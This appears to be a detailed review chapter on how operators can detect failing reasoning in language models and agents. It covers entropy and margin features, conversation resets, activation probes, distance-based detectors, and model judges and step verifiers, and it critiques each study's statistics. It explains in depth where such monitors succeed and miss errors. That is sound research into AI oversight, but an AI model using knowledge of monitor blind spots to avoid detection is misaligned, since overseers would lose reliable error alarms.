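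Thoria and colleagues studied how much of a trace a detector should use. They propose that failures develop in one of two ways. In a committed failure, the model settles on a wrong path early, so the early tokens are the most informative and later ones mostly add noise. In persistent uncertainty, the model never settles, and signs of failure accumulate until the end of the trace.

They tested this on mathematics, science and programming questions, with models ranging from Qwen3.5-2B to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model wrote one trace per question. The team computed the entropy, the margin and three related measures at every token, then used the mean and maximum of each as ten features. They calculated these features over the first 128, 256, 400, 512, 1,024 and 2,048 tokens, and over the full trace. For each length, they trained a logistic regression to predict wrong answers from the features and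 measured its PR-AUC on held-out questions. They removed any text after the final answer because failed traces are often longer, and the classifier could have used length to identify them.

If PR-AUC peaks at one of the shorter lengths and then falls, Thoria and colleagues call the pattern committed failure and the position of the peak the commitment point. With Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, PR-AUC was 0.43 for the first 256 tokens and 0.37 for the full trace. With Llama 3.1 8B on competition mathematics, it kept rising and reached 0.82 for the full trace, which is the pattern of persistent uncertainty. (The scores of the two models aren't directly comparable, since PR-AUC depends on the failure rate.)

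These labels describe a model's results on a whole data set, not a single wrong answer, and a model's label can change from one data set to another. gpt-oss-20b showed persistent uncertainty on school mathematics and committed failure on competition mathematics. An operator would therefore need a set of checked answers from their own task to know how much of a trace to read.

Of 23 pairs of model and data set, 14 showed committed failure and 9 showed persistent uncertainty. (Gemma's results on competition mathematics count as four pairs because the team split them by difficulty.) Thoria and colleagues report that their predictions held in 20 pairs. In all 14 committed pairs, some early part of the trace predicted failure better than the whole trace did. In six of the nine persistent pairs, no early part did, and in the other three, an early part did better by a negligible margin.

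The figure of 20 out of 23 makes the theory look better tested than it is. Thoria and colleagues class a pair as committed only if an early part of the trace beats the whole, so all 14 committed pairs were bound to fit the prediction. The best of several lengths will also often beat the whole trace slightly by chance. The clearest cases are Gemma 4 31B on programming and Gemini 2.5 Pro on competition mathematics, where the 95% confidence interval for the advantage excludes zero. Even those intervals do not account for the choice among lengths.

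An early peak doesn't prove that the model settled on a path, either. Half of the features are averages, so routine tokens later in the trace would dilute an early signal whether or not the model had settled. Activations can give more direct evidence of early commitment, because researchers can sometimes read a model's final answer from them before the model writes it.

Across the committed pairs, stopping at the commitment point improved PR-AUC by an average of 0.013 (95% confidence interval 0.005 to 0.020). This gain is too small to matter for accuracy, but the result is useful because it implies that, for some models and tasks, a detector performs just as well when it reads only the first few hundred tokens. It could therefore raise an alarm before the model finishes.

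### Where the method applies

Thoria and colleagues say the method needs a failure rate between 15% and 60%. Below that range there are too few failures to estimate PR-AUC reliably, and above it the model is so weak that noise obscures the signal. However, they dropped a pair for falling outside the range only if its ROC AUC was also below 0.55. This favours the method somewhat, because pairs outside the range stayed in when the detector worked.

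Under this rule, the team excluded Qwen3.5-9B on competition mathematics (failure rate 14.6%, ROC AUC 0.43) and Llama 3.1 8B on graduate-level science questions (failure rate 63.4%, ROC AUC 0.40). They excluded other pairs because fewer than about ten failures remained after they removed the text following the answer. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the science questions, only 18 of 198 traces were usable, and 4 of those were failures. They also excluded all four models tested on law-school admission questions.

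A warehouse assistant with a 5% error rate would fall well below the range. An operator with thousands of checked answers might still collect enough wrong answers to train and test a classifier, but Thoria and colleagues worked with at most about 1,300 questions per data set.

Token probabilities from one trace were also a much weaker signal than agreement among repeated answers. On the science questions, the ten features had a PR-AUC of about 0.42, compared with about 0.78 for agreement among 15 answers. One of the three models was Gemma 4 31B, and the team had classed its failures on these questions as weakly committed. Agreement should have been a poor signal if Gemma repeated the same wrong answer each time, but it still did better than the token probabilities. Combining the two signals raised PR-AUC by 0.026 to 0.045, although the confidence intervals include zero.

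Token probabilities may be more useful for deciding when repeated sampling is worth the extra compute. The team ranked the science questions by how certain Gemma's single trace looked. Skipping the extra samples for the most certain 30% would have missed none of the 20 questions on which the majority answer was wrong.

### Early and late instability

Uncertainty may mean different things at different points in a trace. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly*, measured instability at token t as

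Iₜ = Hₜ + Dₜ,

where Hₜ is the entropy and Dₜ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the probabilities at this step and the previous one. The divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical and ln 2, or about 0.69, when they have no tokens in common. The score for a trace is its highest value of Iₜ.

On 1,319 school mathematics problems, this score predicted wrong answers with a ROC AUC of 0.64 to 0.71 for six models of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. On questions that required combining facts from several passages, the range was 0.57 to 0.68. Nearly all of the score's predictive power came from entropy. In a test on 300 problems with Llama 3.2 1B, entropy alone had a ROC AUC of 0.650, the change between steps had 0.511, and the two combined had 0.657. The change is probably uninformative because the likely next words differ at almost every step of ordinary prose.

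Chen and colleagues then looked at when instability peaked in 100 traces from the same model.

| Position of the peak | Traces | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 57 | 46% |
| Second quarter | 29 | 35% |
| Second half | 14 | 14% |

They explain the pattern by arguing that after an early change of direction, the model can still work through the consequences and correct a mistake, whereas after a late one it has few steps left before the answer. They also prove formally that late corrections are less likely to succeed, but the proof assumes that a model needs a minimum number of steps to recover, so it does not test the explanation.

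The evidence on timing is limited because only 14 traces had a late peak. Two of them were correct, which gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of roughly 4% to 40%. A further check found a similar pattern within the first 50 tokens, where accuracy was 54% when the peak came in the first quarter of that window and 28% when it came in the second half. This supports a link between timing and accuracy, but it weakens the explanation that late peaks leave too little room to recover, since a peak at token 30 or 40 usually leaves plenty. Harder problems might instead produce both later peaks and more errors.

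Instability can also accompany a useful correction. In 900 traces from the same model, the gap in log probability between the two most likely tokens narrowed by 1.82 at the peak of instability in correct traces, compared with 1.05 in wrong ones. Similar bursts of uncertainty often preceded a recovery when researchers tampered with a trace.

On one set of logic questions, the expected relationship between the score and correctness was reversed. Llama 3.2 1B got only 2.7% of 300 questions right, and the few correct traces were nearly always less stable than the wrong ones (ROC AUC 0.054). Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the low accuracy probably reflects how the team extracted and matched the answers as well as how the model reasoned. Chen and colleagues attribute the reversal to wrong answers that the model produced with little instability, errors that they acknowledge their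 method cannot detect.

### Resetting a conversation when entropy jumps

An operator can also compare uncertainty across the turns of a conversation. Khalid, Jeyaganthan and colleagues (2025), in *ERGO*, average the entropy of all tokens in each reply and subtract the previous reply's average. If the increase exceeds a threshold, the system resets the conversation in three steps:

1. The model rewrites all the user's messages so far as a single prompt.
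2. A new instance of the model, which has not seen the earlier conversation, answers that prompt.
3. The conversation continues from the new prompt and answer, without the old replies.

The threshold for GPT-4.1 was 0.2 nats, so a rise in entropy from 0.20 to 0.45 would trigger a reset. The rule compares only neighbouring turns, so a steady rise of 0.1 per turn would never trigger one. Khalid and colleagues set each threshold from about 80 turns of school mathematics problems. They chose a percentile of the entropy increases close to the model's accuracy on such problems, so a model that solved 90% of them would reset only after the largest tenth of increases.

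They tested ERGO with five models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.1 8B, on Laban and Hayashi's tasks, in which the instructions arrive over several turns. ERGO raised the average score over all models and tasks from about 43 to 67 out of 100, a 56.6% improvement over the ordinary conversation. The average was 69 when the models received all the instructions at once. Aptitude rose by 24.7% and unreliability fell by 35.3%.

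Resets cannot explain the whole gain. GPT-4o's average score rose by 24 points, but on average it reset only once every 51 turns, and a question took about six turns. At most about 12% of questions therefore included a reset, so resets could have added no more than about 12 points. Resets were also too rare to explain the whole gain for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. Khalid and colleagues took the scores for ordinary conversations from Laban and Hayashi's paper instead of rerunning the conversations, so differences between the two experiments may account for the rest.

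It is also unclear how much the timing of the resets matters. Khalid and colleagues compared ERGO with resets at random and at every fifth turn, using Llama 3.1 8B and 50 questions per task. On database queries, ERGO gained 40 points and the fixed schedule 26, but ERGO made 96 resets and the fixed schedule only 44. On a task that involved calling software functions, ERGO gained 12.5 points with 41 resets, while the fixed schedule gained 8.5 and random timing 4.5, both with more resets. The second result is better evidence for the entropy signal, but ERGO's advantage over the fixed schedule is only two questions in 50. They do not report a hit rate or false-alarm rate for the entropy jumps.

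In the warehouse ledger, a reset could correct the total for B by discarding the assistant's wrong replies. But if the assistant kept copying the wrong total with little uncertainty, entropy would not jump and no reset would happen. A reset can also lose information that appeared only in the assistant's replies. The experiment used short conversations, with prompts averaging about 300 tokens, so the results are weak evidence about a ledger after 100 turns.

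### Which providers release token probabilities

Many of the strongest commercial models no longer provide the data these methods need. OpenAI's developer guide, *Using GPT-6*, says to remove requests for token probabilities unless reasoning is switched off. Developers can switch it off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. OpenAI's technical reference also lists probabilities only for the model's messages, and hidden reasoning is available only in encrypted form. To analyse a trace, an operator would have to switch reasoning off and ask the model to write its steps in the visible answer. Even then, support can vary between models. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user got the top 20 probabilities from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4 mini.

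Google offers token probabilities for some models. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to request between 1 and 20 alternatives per token through Vertex AI. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a developer posting as J_Kvt reports that these requests work with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with the two newer models. The post can't establish whether Google withdrew the feature on purpose.

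*OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, Anthropic's documentation for using Claude through OpenAI's software, lists the setting for token probabilities as ignored. A request for the probabilities may therefore return an ordinary answer without an error message, so monitoring software should check that they are present.

If a provider releases only the top 20 probabilities, an operator can still compute the margin exactly but will underestimate entropy. Suppose the top 20 tokens share 90% of the probability and the other 10% is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens. Leaving out those 1,000 tokens lowers the entropy estimate by 0.10 × ln 10,000, or 0.92 nats. The error is largest when many tokens are plausible, which is when high entropy would be the strongest warning sign.

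The limit seems to do little harm, at least for small models. When Chen and colleagues used 20 probabilities per token instead of 100 on the full set of school mathematics problems, ROC AUC fell by at most about 0.01 for any of the six models. The limit may matter more for short answers. Khalid and colleagues partly blame it for GPT-4.1's small improvement in writing captions for data tables, but they did not test whether more probabilities would have helped. The model's score rose from 28.6 to 31.0 out of 100, compared with 54.4 when it received all the instructions at once.

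## What do internal activations reveal?

A language model computes its token probabilities from the activations in its last layer, so the activations contain all the information in the probabilities and may contain more. When an assistant copies a wrong stock total with near certainty, the probabilities don't reveal the error, but the activations may still differ from those for a correct total. Researchers usually look for such differences by training a probe on the activations.

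### Training a probe

At every token, each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, 3,584 of them in Qwen2.5-7B. Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, turn these numbers into an error detector in five steps:

1. Have the model solve 100 mathematics problems, and label each answer right or wrong.
2. Record the activations at the last token of each trace, in several layers.
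3. For each layer, fit a logistic regression, p = σ(w·h + b). Here h is the list of activations, p is the estimated probability of an error, w and b are the fitted weights, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).
4. Keep the layer whose probe best separates right from wrong answers in cross-validation.
5. Compute p for new answers, and flag those above a threshold.

Suppose a layer had only two activations, and the fitted weights were w = (2, −1) and b = −1. An answer with activations (1.5, 0.5) would get σ(1.5), or an 82% probability of error. One with (0.2, 0.6) would get σ(−1.2), or 23%.

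The probe for Qwen2.5-3B had the best held-out result, a ROC AUC of 0.95 on 200 new problems, compared with 0.82 for agreement among five answers and 0.67 for stated confidence. The probes for Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B reached 0.72 and 0.74, and a second test of Qwen2.5-3B, on 89 traces, gave 0.80.

Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, found that the signal is strongest at the words that state the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. Reading Mistral-7B's activations at those words instead of at the last token raised ROC AUC from 0.74 to 0.92 on mathematics and from 0.71 to 0.85 on trivia. The best measure based on token probabilities reached 0.71 on mathematics and 0.75 on trivia.

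A probe may pick up clues that anyone could find in the text. Yuan and colleagues compared a probe on the first reasoning step (0.79) with a classifier that used only the words in that step (0.59), and concluded that the activations hold information that is hidden in the text. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) used a stronger text classifier on complete traces from Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters. It used eleven features, such as the position of the final answer and the frequency of checking or backtracking. Its ROC AUC was 0.77 to 0.78, against 0.81 for the probe. At least for finished traces, an operator who can read the reasoning may therefore get most of the benefit without activations.

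A probe could also be recognising hard problems instead of wrong answers. To test this, Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong traces for the same problem. Wrong traces had higher error scores on average, but the gap was small in Qwen2.5-14B, and no model had more than 24 problems with both kinds of trace. When the team used the probe to pick one of 12 traces per problem, Qwen2.5-3B got 62% right, compared with 56% for a random pick and 75% for the majority answer. One would expect this result from a probe that responds largely to difficulty.

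Orgad and colleagues had more success with the same kind of test, using a probe to choose among 30 answers to each question. Mistral-7B's accuracy rose on all three tasks. Some of the largest gains, of 30 to 40 percentage points, came on questions where a majority vote would choose the wrong answer because the model usually repeated it and only occasionally gave the right one.

### Measuring distance from familiar activations

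A probe needs examples of wrong answers. A distance-based detector needs only a collection of ordinary activations, and it flags new ones that lie far from them. A standard measure is the Mahalanobis distance,

d(h) = √((h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)),

where μ is the average of the collection and Σ is its covariance matrix, which records how much each activation varies and how they vary together. Multiplying by Σ⁻¹ gives more weight to deviations in directions where the collection varies little.

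Suppose again there are only two activations, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that their correlation is 0.8, so they usually rise and fall together. The formula becomes d² = (x² − 1.6xy + y²)/0.36. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) are both an ordinary distance of 2.8 from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are 2.1 and 6.3. The point (2, −2) is more unusual because one activation is high while the other is low.

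With 3,584 activations, Σ has about 6.4 million distinct entries, and it can be inverted only if the collection contains more examples than activations. An engineer can simplify Σ, for example by ignoring the correlations, but would then lose the distinction in this example.

Unfamiliar activations, like unfamiliar images, do not always mean the answer is wrong. A model can also give a wrong answer while its activations are ordinary. For example, if the assistant adds 30 crates to a total that is already 40 too low, the new total is wrong even though the addition is routine.

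An operator who has labelled failures can instead compute one average for right answers and another for wrong ones, and see which is closer to a new answer. *CLUE* (2025) builds a verifier for mathematical reasoning from success and failure averages of this kind, using 32 solutions per problem. If both groups have the same covariance, the difference between the squared Mahalanobis distances is

d²(right) − d²(wrong) = 2hᵀΣ⁻¹(μ_wrong − μ_right) + constant.

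This is a weighted sum of the activations, like w·h + b, so the comparison is a linear probe with a different way of choosing the weights.

### Reading the answer before the model writes it

A probe can also predict which answer a model will give. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma et al., 2026) tested this on two large open reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. The probes used activations from an unfinished reasoning trace to predict which of four options the model would choose. Linear probes on single tokens did little better than chance, so the researchers used attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token so far. For comparison, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the text up to that point revealed an answer.

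On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly test recall, the probes accurately predicted the final choice from the start of the trace, well before Gemini could identify it. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% from the first step to the last. In one of these traces, the model wrote that it needed to recall a term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence hardly moved. On the harder science questions of GPQA, the probes began near chance and improved gradually, and for DeepSeek-R1 they improved at almost the same rate as Gemini.

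The probe predicts the model's final choice early, whether that choice is right or wrong, so this is not yet a way to detect errors. If a probe predicted a total of 80 with 95% confidence at the start of a ledger answer, an operator could start checking that total immediately, but would still need a way to check it.

When a model commits to an answer early, the rest of its trace seems unlikely to correct a mistake. Stopping DeepSeek-R1 on MMLU-Redux once the probe reached 95% confidence saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of the original accuracy. Traces with high confidence throughout had fewer than half as many reconsiderations, realisations and changes of direction per step as other traces.

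However, a probe that seems to detect a model's decision may sometimes detect only the candidate answer the model is about to mention. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes to predict a model's next-mentioned candidate and its final answer. They read Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before it named a wrong candidate in a reasoning trace that later reached the right answer. The probes identified the upcoming candidate 97% of the time, compared with 23% by chance, and the final answer 22% of the time, compared with 19% by chance.

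By contrast, for Qwen3-8B on MMLU questions, the final answer was easier to predict than the next candidate. The probe in this experiment read the whole trace so far. This setting is closer to the one Boppana and colleagues used, so the objection does not overturn their finding. But the model, task and probe all changed between the two experiments, and Han and colleagues could not determine which change mattered.

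On some tasks, activations early in the reasoning may not reveal the model's eventual decision. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines models that can act or abstain. Through the first three quarters of the reasoning, probes predicted the decision with a ROC AUC of 0.64 to 0.68, no better than a classifier that used only text. At the end, the AUC was 0.98. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) handles unreliable readings by waiting until a probe has labelled several steps in a row as a final guess. A longer wait makes premature readings rarer but leaves less time to intervene.

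### Predicting and locating errors

Early detection requires a probe trained on correctness. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a probe to predict whether the next intermediate answer in a trace would be right. For an eight-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% when the answer was complete. It was 14% lower a tenth of the way through the text leading up to the answer and 10% lower halfway through, so most of the signal was already present early in that text.

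Subhnil and colleagues asked whether a probe can find the step that ruins a reasoning trace. They had the model write 8 or more new continuations from each of many points along every wrong trace, and counted how many reached the right answer. They considered a trace lost from the first point where the success rate was 10% or lower and stayed there. Some problems were out of the model's reach from the start, some traces were lost partway through, and the rest were still recoverable at the end.

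The probe on the eight-billion-parameter model missed 81% of the traces that a single step had ruined, compared with 47% of those still recoverable at the end. A miss is a wrong trace that the probe rated at least 50% likely to be right, so a higher cutoff would miss fewer. A probe trained on the success rates of the continuations showed the opposite pattern, rating ruined traces lower than recoverable ones, so how a probe is trained affects which failures it catches.

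No single probe located the step that caused the failure better than a rule that used only the length of the trace to predict a late step. In the warehouse ledger example, a similar probe might flag a wrong total but not help anyone trace the error to the delivery at turn 7.

### Collapsed representations

Researchers can also compare activations across many inputs to see whether a model still represents those inputs differently from one another. In *Collapse-Aware Regularization for Reliable Reasoning Under Distribution Shift*, Vo and Nguyen (2026) call a loss of this variety "representation collapse" and measure it in two ways.

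Effective rank estimates how many independent directions the activations use. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* describes the usual calculation, which starts from the eigenvalues λᵢ of the activations' covariance matrix. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one of the matrix's main directions. If pᵢ = λᵢ/Σλⱼ is each direction's share of the variance, the effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ). Four directions with equal variance give 4, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give about 1.2.

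Average cosine alignment measures how closely the activations for different inputs point in the same direction. It is the mean of hᵢ·hⱼ/(‖hᵢ‖‖hⱼ‖) over pairs of inputs, and a value near 1 means the activations are nearly parallel. The two measures can give conflicting results, as in these sets of four inputs with two activations each.

| Activations | Effective rank | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
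| (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 2 | −0.33 |
| (11, 0), (10, 1), (9, 0), (10, −1) | 2 | 0.99 |
| (1, 0), (2, 0), (−1, 0), (−2, 0) | 1 | −0.33 |
| (10, 0), (11, 0), (12, 0), (13, 0) | 1 | 1.00 |

The second set is the first with 10 added to the same activation in every input. This makes the activation vectors nearly parallel but leaves the effective rank unchanged, because covariance does not depend on the mean.

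Vo and Nguyen combine both signs into a Collapse Risk Criterion, which they use to choose between checkpoints, the copies of a model that developers save during training. Developers often pick the checkpoint with the lowest error on familiar validation data, but it may not be the one that copes best with unfamiliar problems. The criterion also needs only familiar data, yet on four reasoning benchmarks and three types of model, it correlated more strongly with errors under distribution shift than validation loss or standard confidence scores did. Choosing checkpoints with it improved results on deeper problems and on new templates or rules, with little loss of performance on familiar ones. Vo and Nguyen describe it as a practical substitute for testing on shifted data and say it carries no formal guarantee.

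The criterion describes how activations vary over a set of inputs, so it rates a whole checkpoint and cannot flag individual wrong answers. *Student Guides Teacher* (2026) computes effective rank over a window of recent tokens in a single trace. It hypothesizes that the rank falls when reasoning collapses into repetition or loops.

### Moving a probe to another task

The main objection to probes is that they learn features of their training task instead of a general sign of error. Orgad and colleagues trained probes on each of ten datasets and tested them on the others. Most had a ROC AUC above 0.5 on the new task, but they rarely beat the best measure based on token probabilities, which needs no training. Probes transferred better between tasks that require similar skills, such as two kinds of factual recall.

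Even these results somewhat overstate how well the probes perform, because the team counted a ROC AUC of 0.3 as 0.7. A probe that ranks answers in reverse contains information, but an operator would need labelled answers from the new task to know the ranking was reversed.

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, compared probes' weights to find out why probes transfer poorly between tasks. Across seven datasets, most pairs of probes had weights with a cosine similarity below 0.5, and pairs with more similar weights transferred better (a correlation of 0.59). Training a probe on several other tasks at once did not fix the poor transfer. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) found even less similarity in five models, with no cosine above 0.31 between directions for science, biology and questions about common misconceptions.

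Probes lose less performance when transferred between related reasoning tasks. Zhang, Chen and colleagues trained probes on one dataset and tested them on another, using three mathematics collections and KnowLogic, a set of multiple-choice logic problems. The table shows ROC AUC for the eight-billion-parameter model and, in brackets, the change from a probe trained on the test task.

| Training task | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
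|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 | 0.80 (−0.04) | 0.69 (−0.11) | 0.56 (−0.11) |
| MATH | 0.83 (+0.01) | 0.84 | 0.76 (−0.04) | 0.63 (−0.04) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (−0.05) | 0.74 (−0.10) | 0.81 (+0.01) | 0.67 |

The average loss over the nine transfers is about 0.05. But a probe that still ranks answers well after transfer can give misleading probabilities. The probe trained on KnowLogic ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME, yet its average calibration error was 0.31, compared with 0.10 for the AIME probe. An alarm threshold set on logic problems could therefore produce very different hit and false-alarm rates on mathematics.

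There is some evidence that probes transfer more broadly within a task. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) trained probes on four types of error in corrupted traces and tested them on a fifth. The probes flagged the fifth type in all five models, which makes it less likely that they learned only the surface signs of each type. However, corrupted traces may differ from a model's own mistakes in ways that a probe can detect.

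Retraining a probe may not fully restore its performance, because the activations can become less informative. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, altered true and false statements with typos, unusual word order and translation, then trained and tested new probes on the altered versions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' ROC AUC started at 0.96 or more on simple statements and fell as the text became less like the model's training data. On a multiple-choice test, AUC fell even for questions the model had answered correctly. These experiments concern facts, and reasoning errors may behave differently.

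### Who can use these methods

Only someone with a model's weights can use these methods directly. A customer of a closed model would have to rely on the provider to run the probe and report its score.

A linear probe adds little computation for operators who have access to the model's activations, because the model produces them anyway. Collecting labelled answers takes more work, though Yuan and colleagues found that 20 training problems were enough for Qwen2.5-3B on one type of mathematics test. The operator would need new labels for each task and would have to retest the probe after any change to the model's weights, since the same activation may no longer have the same meaning.

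## Can another model, or the model itself, notice the decline?

An operator can ask a second model to check a model's written work, or ask the model to check itself. Both methods need only text, so they work even with closed models, whose activations the operator can't read. They help only if the checker can recognise errors that the model didn't notice when it made them.

### Judges and step verifiers

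A model judge is a language model that assesses another model's work. It may receive only the question and final answer, or the reasoning trace as well. For an agent, it can receive the whole record of messages, tool calls and tool results. It returns a label or score, usually with a short explanation. A step verifier receives the same record but scores each step, so it can also show where the work went wrong.

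*AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models as step verifiers. Each verifier received a task, the definitions of the available tools and the full record of an agent's attempt. It labelled each of the agent's messages +1 if it was correct and useful, 0 if it was neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it was wrong or harmful. Later steps that depended on an error also counted as −1 until the agent corrected it. In the warehouse ledger, crediting the 40 crates to warehouse C would be labelled −1, and so would every total for B that relied on that entry.

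The best verifier, Gemini 3 Flash Preview with reasoning, agreed with human experts on 81.6% of 8,509 steps. The experts had labelled roughly 63% of the steps +1 (correct), so a verifier that approved everything would score about the same. Llama 3.3 70B scored 54.4%, worse than approving everything. Gemini found the first wrong step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 65.8% of the 1,000 records. It also tended to label wrong and neutral steps as correct, which would make it miss errors in use.

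A judge's performance also depends on what it sees and what the operator asks. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated customer-support desk. A 14-billion-parameter judge saw only the customer's request and the final reply, which these faults left unchanged. It still flagged 34% to 76% of the faulty runs, depending on the type of fault, so its flags can't have been responses to the faults. Mohammadi therefore recommends subtracting the judge's flag rate on the matching clean runs from its rate on the faulty ones.

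When the same judge saw every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all of these faults and none of 100 clean runs, a difference of 1.00 between the two rates. When it saw every step but was told to assess only the reply, the difference was 0.69. Real mistakes are probably harder to spot than single faults planted in a simple simulation, but the comparison is a good reason to ask the judge to check every step.

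The cost of using a judge depends mainly on how often it rereads the record. If an agent takes 120 steps of 1,000 tokens each, reading the record once at the end takes 120,000 tokens. Rereading everything after every step takes about 7.3 million, although a provider can reduce the cost by reusing computation on text the judge has already read. A smaller judge is cheaper but often less accurate. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on choosing the better of two responses to contexts of 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The small model Kev-4B chose correctly 62.5% of the time and GPT-5.6 about 82%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

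### A judge and a probe on the same agent

In *The cognitive companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) compared a judge with a probe on the agent's activations. The agent and the judge both ran on Gemma 4 E4B, a small open model. After every second step, the judge read the agent's last three steps and returned a status (on track, looping, drifting or stuck), a one-sentence reason and, if needed, guidance. The software then added the guidance to the agent's context. The judge took about 11% of the running time.

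In early tests on the liar paradox, this reduced repetition by 52% to 62%, measured by word overlap between consecutive steps. The probe added no measurable running time, and its best version had a ROC AUC of 0.840.

These figures do not show which method detects degraded reasoning better. The probe learned from only 35 examples, of which the judge had labeled 10 as degraded. Its ROC AUC therefore measures how well it predicts the judge's labels, which Khan and Khan did not check against human labels. The 0.840 was also the best result from four layers, and the other three scored between 0.72 and 0.78. A second round of data collection produced only three degraded examples, too few to calculate a reliable ROC AUC.

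The judge's early success did not carry over to a larger test with six tasks, where on average it barely changed repetition (by 0.01 standard deviations) or quality (by 0.05). The probe reduced repetition by 0.65 and raised quality by 0.47, but its effects varied widely between tasks, and the agent's own model had scored the quality. Khan and Khan suggest using such monitors on tasks that tend to cause loops, but the judge raised quality by 0.71 on one of the two tasks of this kind and lowered it by 0.82 on the other. They describe the work as a feasibility study, and it doesn't support a stronger conclusion.

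A judge that reads only the last three steps would also miss the error in the ledger. By turn 57, those steps would be consistent with each other and would not include the delivery at turn 7.

### Finding the error in a long record

In a more demanding test, the judge gets the record of a failed run and must find the decisive error, the earliest mistake whose correction would have led to success. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline agent whose customer wanted an upgrade for at most $200. At step 25, the agent offered to upgrade only the outbound flight, although the airline's rules required the same cabin class for the whole booking. The payment then failed repeatedly, and the agent tried other ways to pay before it passed the customer to a person. The decisive error was the offer at step 25, but someone reading the end of the record would see a payment problem.

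Early results on this task were poor. Who&When is a collection of failed runs by groups of agents. In the 2025 study that introduced it, the best method identified the exact step in 14.2% of cases, according to figures that Jarmak cites. *TRAIL* (2025), a related test with 148 annotated records, reports a best score of 11%, from Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeFA*, found that newer models did little better on Who&When with a simple prompt. GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max identified the exact step in 15% to 18% of 184 records. Accuracy rose to between 49% and 53% when the models mapped which steps used information from earlier ones and traced how each suspicious step affected the rest of the run. This took almost nine model calls per record. With the simple prompt, the same models scored 68% to 72% on Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which researchers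 planted the errors. Tests with planted errors may therefore make a judge look better than it would be in use.

Exact-step scores also depend on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 15% in the test by Deng and colleagues. Qi and colleagues gave it the same 184 records with a different simple prompt, and their results work out to 35%. Part of the gap may come from how the prompts number the steps, because another 31% of the model's answers in Deng and colleagues' test were off by exactly one step.

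*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) finds that 45% of the hand-crafted failures recorded in Who&When ended when a provider's content filter stopped the run. The surrounding software then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so that answer is poor evidence about the agents' reasoning.

Judges in these tests know that the run failed, so the results give no false-alarm rate. An operator trying to detect a decline doesn't know which runs have failed.

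### Do judges get worse as records get longer?

Qi and colleagues gave seven models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, records of failed attempts from several sources and asked them to identify the exact step that caused each failure. All seven are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

| Type of record | Average number of steps | Correct step, lowest to highest of seven judges |
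|---|---|---|
| Who&When, automatically generated agents | 9 | 29–47% |
| GAIA, research questions | 29 | 20–35% |
| τ²-Bench, customer service | 29 | 42–53% |
| Who&When, hand-crafted agents | 52 | 12–28% |
| WebShop, online shopping | 52 | 14–32% |
| ALFWorld, simulated household tasks | 60 | 9–19% |
| SWE-Bench Pro, programming | 120 | 7–17% |

Accuracy was much lower on the longest records, but length can't be the only cause. GAIA and τ²-Bench records are about equally long, yet their scores differ by roughly 20 points. The software also cut text from long records before the judges saw them. The programming records were harder for people too, whose agreement about the decisive step was 0.67, compared with 0.91 for customer service, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

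A longer record also makes the decisive error harder to find, because there are more steps to choose from. In a sample of 50 failed records, Qi and colleagues found an average of 7.6 errors per record, only one of which was decisive, and longer records contained more errors. A judge could therefore identify the exact step less often even if it assessed each step as well as before.

Step labels largely avoid this problem, since the verifier chooses among the same three labels for every step. Fan and colleagues found that step accuracy was 4 to 13 points lower on the longest quarter of the records in each data set, and accuracy on the first error was 11 to 22 points lower. These drops are better evidence that the judges themselves get worse, although the longest records may also come from harder tasks. Gemini 3 Flash was fairly stable with reasoning on but lost substantial accuracy without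 it.

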